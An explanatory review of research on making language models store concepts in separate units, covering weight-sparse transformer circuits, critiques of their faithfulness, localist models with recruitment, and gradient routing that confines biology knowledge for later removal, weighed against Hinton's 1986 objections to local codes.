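A fact is hard to delete from an ordinary language model because the neurons that encode it also encode other facts. Some researchers therefore try to train networks to store different content in separate units, rather than using sparse autoencoders to find better units after training. Hinton and colleagues argued in 1986 that local codes need spare units, do not generalize automatically and waste capacity. Researchers can measure some of these drawbacks in networks trained to keep content separate.

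### A transformer with most of its weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron connects to only a few of these dimensions, which the researchers call channels. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favours compact representations.

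After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights in each table that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of weights kept usually falls gradually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because each step still computes an update for every weight. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

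The researchers then looked for the part of the network that performs a given task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave an on-off switch to each neuron and to each channel that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. Keeping the weights fixed, they trained the switches to turn off as many of these neurons and channels as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Any neuron or channel that is off is held at its average activation over the training text.

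The circuit is what remains, and its size is its number of nonzero weights. Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed.

### How the network closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. With the activations rounded to simple values, they look like this:

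| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer carries the information to the end of the string. Attention heads compare a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copy values from the tokens that match best. Here the key is the quote detector, the value is the quote type, and the query is nearly constant.

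Suppose the match is 6 for the opening quote and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. Each token's share of the head's attention is proportional to e raised to the power of its match, so the opening quote gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%. The head's output is then about 0.95 after a double quote and −0.95 after a single one, and the network predicts the corresponding closing mark.

This resembles the colour-and-shape code, with one unit for whether a quote is present and another for its type. An observer can read either unit alone, at least on this task. However, this circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues checked the same parts on ordinary code and found that some, but not all, also had a single meaning there. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several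 units that also did other things, though much less than in dense models.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the circuit should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

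### Are the circuits really there?

That successful prediction matters because searching for small circuits can produce misleading ones. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But he also tested a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten parts.

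A circuit can also get the right answers in a different way from the full network. In one of Drori's tasks, the last word had to be "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in the sentence. He searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also works. On sentences with two men or two women, the full network gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many circuits gave it almost no probability.

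Drori turned parts off by setting them to zero. This gives smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but may be less faithful. He blames the search, not sparse training itself. The bracket circuit has passed a test on the complete network, but the 16-fold figure depends entirely on the search.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time, so the units here are connections, not neurons. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the effect and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. It also had to apply to no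 more than half of the text.

| Model | Rule passes on the text it came from | Rule passes on new text | Rule passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia 70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights tested. Sparse training helps, but about 85% of these weights fail the strictest test even in the best model. Some of the failing weights may have a role that such simple rules can't express. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

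One neuron in the code model responds to numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights has its own rule, and these include rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The neuron is a local representation of "number", and the more specific contents have their own connections into it.

### A proposal to recruit capacity for new concepts

Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, proposes a language model with an adjustable degree of locality that adds capacity when its existing divisions are too coarse. The idea comes from recruitment learning, in which a network assigns free units to new concepts. Diederich's model, however, recruits "blocks", which are sets of positions in the text, rather than assigning a neuron to a concept.

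A penalty encourages each attention head to stay within one block. The model adds a block if doing so would reduce the spread of attention by more than the penalty for the extra block plus a threshold, θ. Diederich argues that the model must eventually stop adding blocks, because each one lowers the total loss by at least θ and the loss can't fall below zero. If the loss starts at 4.2 and θ is 0.5, for example, the model can add at most eight blocks.

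He also offers a proof that strong enough penalties keep attention inside the right block. The proof assumes that the right positions already match the query better than the wrong ones by a fixed margin, which is a large part of what needs to be shown. It also gives each block its own share of a head's query and key weights, but a standard transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it is unclear how the result applies.

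That paper contains no experiments. Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, then trained a two-layer model with 23 million parameters on Wikipedia text, using fixed blocks of five tokens and no recruitment. These are some of the results, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between:

| Locality setting | Spread of attention | Equivalent number of positions | Perplexity |
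|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.36 bits | 41 | 8.51 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 bits | 129 | 9.81 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 bits | 141 | 4.65 |
| 0 | 7.18 bits | 145 | 4.66 |

At the 0.6 setting, which Diederich recommends as both interpretable and accurate, attention is almost as spread out as with no locality at all. The setting preserves accuracy because it changes very little. At the strongest setting, perplexity nearly doubles. The perplexities come from separately trained models, so they do not show that one model can change its locality without retraining.

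Even these figures are open to doubt. The models with low perplexity named the next word correctly about 84% of the time after training on roughly two million words. That accuracy is implausibly high for such small models and suggests that they had some access to the words they were predicting. Even if the figures are right, the experiment measures where attention goes, and a head that attends to five neighbouring tokens can still use thoroughly distributed activations.

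### Reserving neurons for biology

Other researchers set aside part of a network for one subject so they can remove it later. The 2024 paper *Gradient Routing* introduced a method for controlling which data update which weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a version of this method to confine knowledge of biology to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model. They trained the model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology.

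The training treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved part | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | on | reserved only |
| Labelled as other subjects | off | all the others |
| Unlabelled | on | all |

During training, the researchers switch off the reserved part for some of the text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

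Some biology always goes unlabelled, because labels are imperfect and biology turns up in articles about other things. The method still works fairly well because the reserved neurons are already active on biology and so absorb most of what the network learns from it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with the Spanish confined to reserved neurons. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

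When the researchers compared models that were equally good at other subjects, removal in the Wikipedia model reduced performance on biology more than leaving the biology articles out of training did. They also retrained the model to see how fast its knowledge of biology would return. It took 350 steps to match a model that had learned biology normally. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment took just as long, so the confined model had apparently kept few useful traces of biology. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, a standard unlearning method, took only 50 steps.

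Performance on unrelated subjects fell modestly, by as much as it would have from training with 5% less computation. The experiment measured prediction loss and did not test dangerous skills. Removal also would not stop someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

Later work has used the approach in bigger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied it to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. In both cases, training changed only small additions to an already trained network. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a model has a shared core and a small module for each restricted capability. Letting a capability's training data update the core more often makes the model better at that capability but separates it less cleanly.

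Gradient routing makes the relation between units and contents one-to-one only if we count each whole group of neurons as a unit and each whole subject as a content. Within a group reserved for biology, facts about frogs and enzymes can share neurons in any way. An observer who sees the group become active can guess that the text is about biology, but the method does not make any single neuron in the group easier to interpret.

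### Finding a unit for a new concept

Hinton and colleagues thought a local network would struggle to find a spare unit with the right connections. They imagined a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The chance that a given unit connects to six particular others is (1/100)⁶, or one in a trillion, so the chance that any of the million does is about one in a million. A distributed network avoids this because it can create a new pattern by slightly adjusting its existing weights.

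Weight-sparse training also avoids it, by starting with every connection and letting any removed connection return. This requires storing and updating the full weight tables throughout training. It also leaves many neurons that never become active, so these networks have spare units but have difficulty using them. The experiments do not test whether a sparse network could add a concept after training. Diederich's recruitment is meant for this situation, but he has not tried that part of his approach.

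To use gradient routing, developers must decide before training which subject gets its own units and how many units it gets. Hinton and colleagues objected to such all-or-none decisions because concepts often separate gradually, as when one pattern divides into two variants.

### Generalization

In a network with one unit per animal, learning that chimpanzees like onions doesn't change what the network predicts about gorillas. The weight-sparse models don't generally have this weakness, because their units often stand for properties. The quote detector, for example, works whatever the string contains. None of the experiments trained a network on a new fact about one item and then measured its predictions about similar items, so they don't show whether sparse models generalize new facts as readily as dense ones.

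The biology experiment does show some loss. A model trained without the biology articles was slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment than one trained on everything, so learning biology normally helps with these related subjects. The model with confined biology was even worse at them after the researchers removed the reserved part. The general 5% penalty could account for some of this, but some loss is expected when a network cannot keep what one subject teaches it about another.

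### How much capacity does locality waste?

The largest measured drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. In a network of fixed size, leaving fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could improve both by making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes the same limit and need for extra computation.

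Hinton and colleagues were concerned with wasted units and connections, which this extra computation does not measure directly. A network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 still performs all 1,000 multiplications on standard hardware, so much of the extra computation may be multiplication by zero. Skipping the zeros is hard because graphics chips are built for dense tables. Gao and colleagues cite one chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense tables and about 60 trillion on everything else. They expect sparse models to remain less efficient even on specialized hardware, because fetching scattered weights one by one takes extra wiring. Testing the 1986 argument would require comparing how many units and nonzero weights sparse and dense networks need for the same performance.
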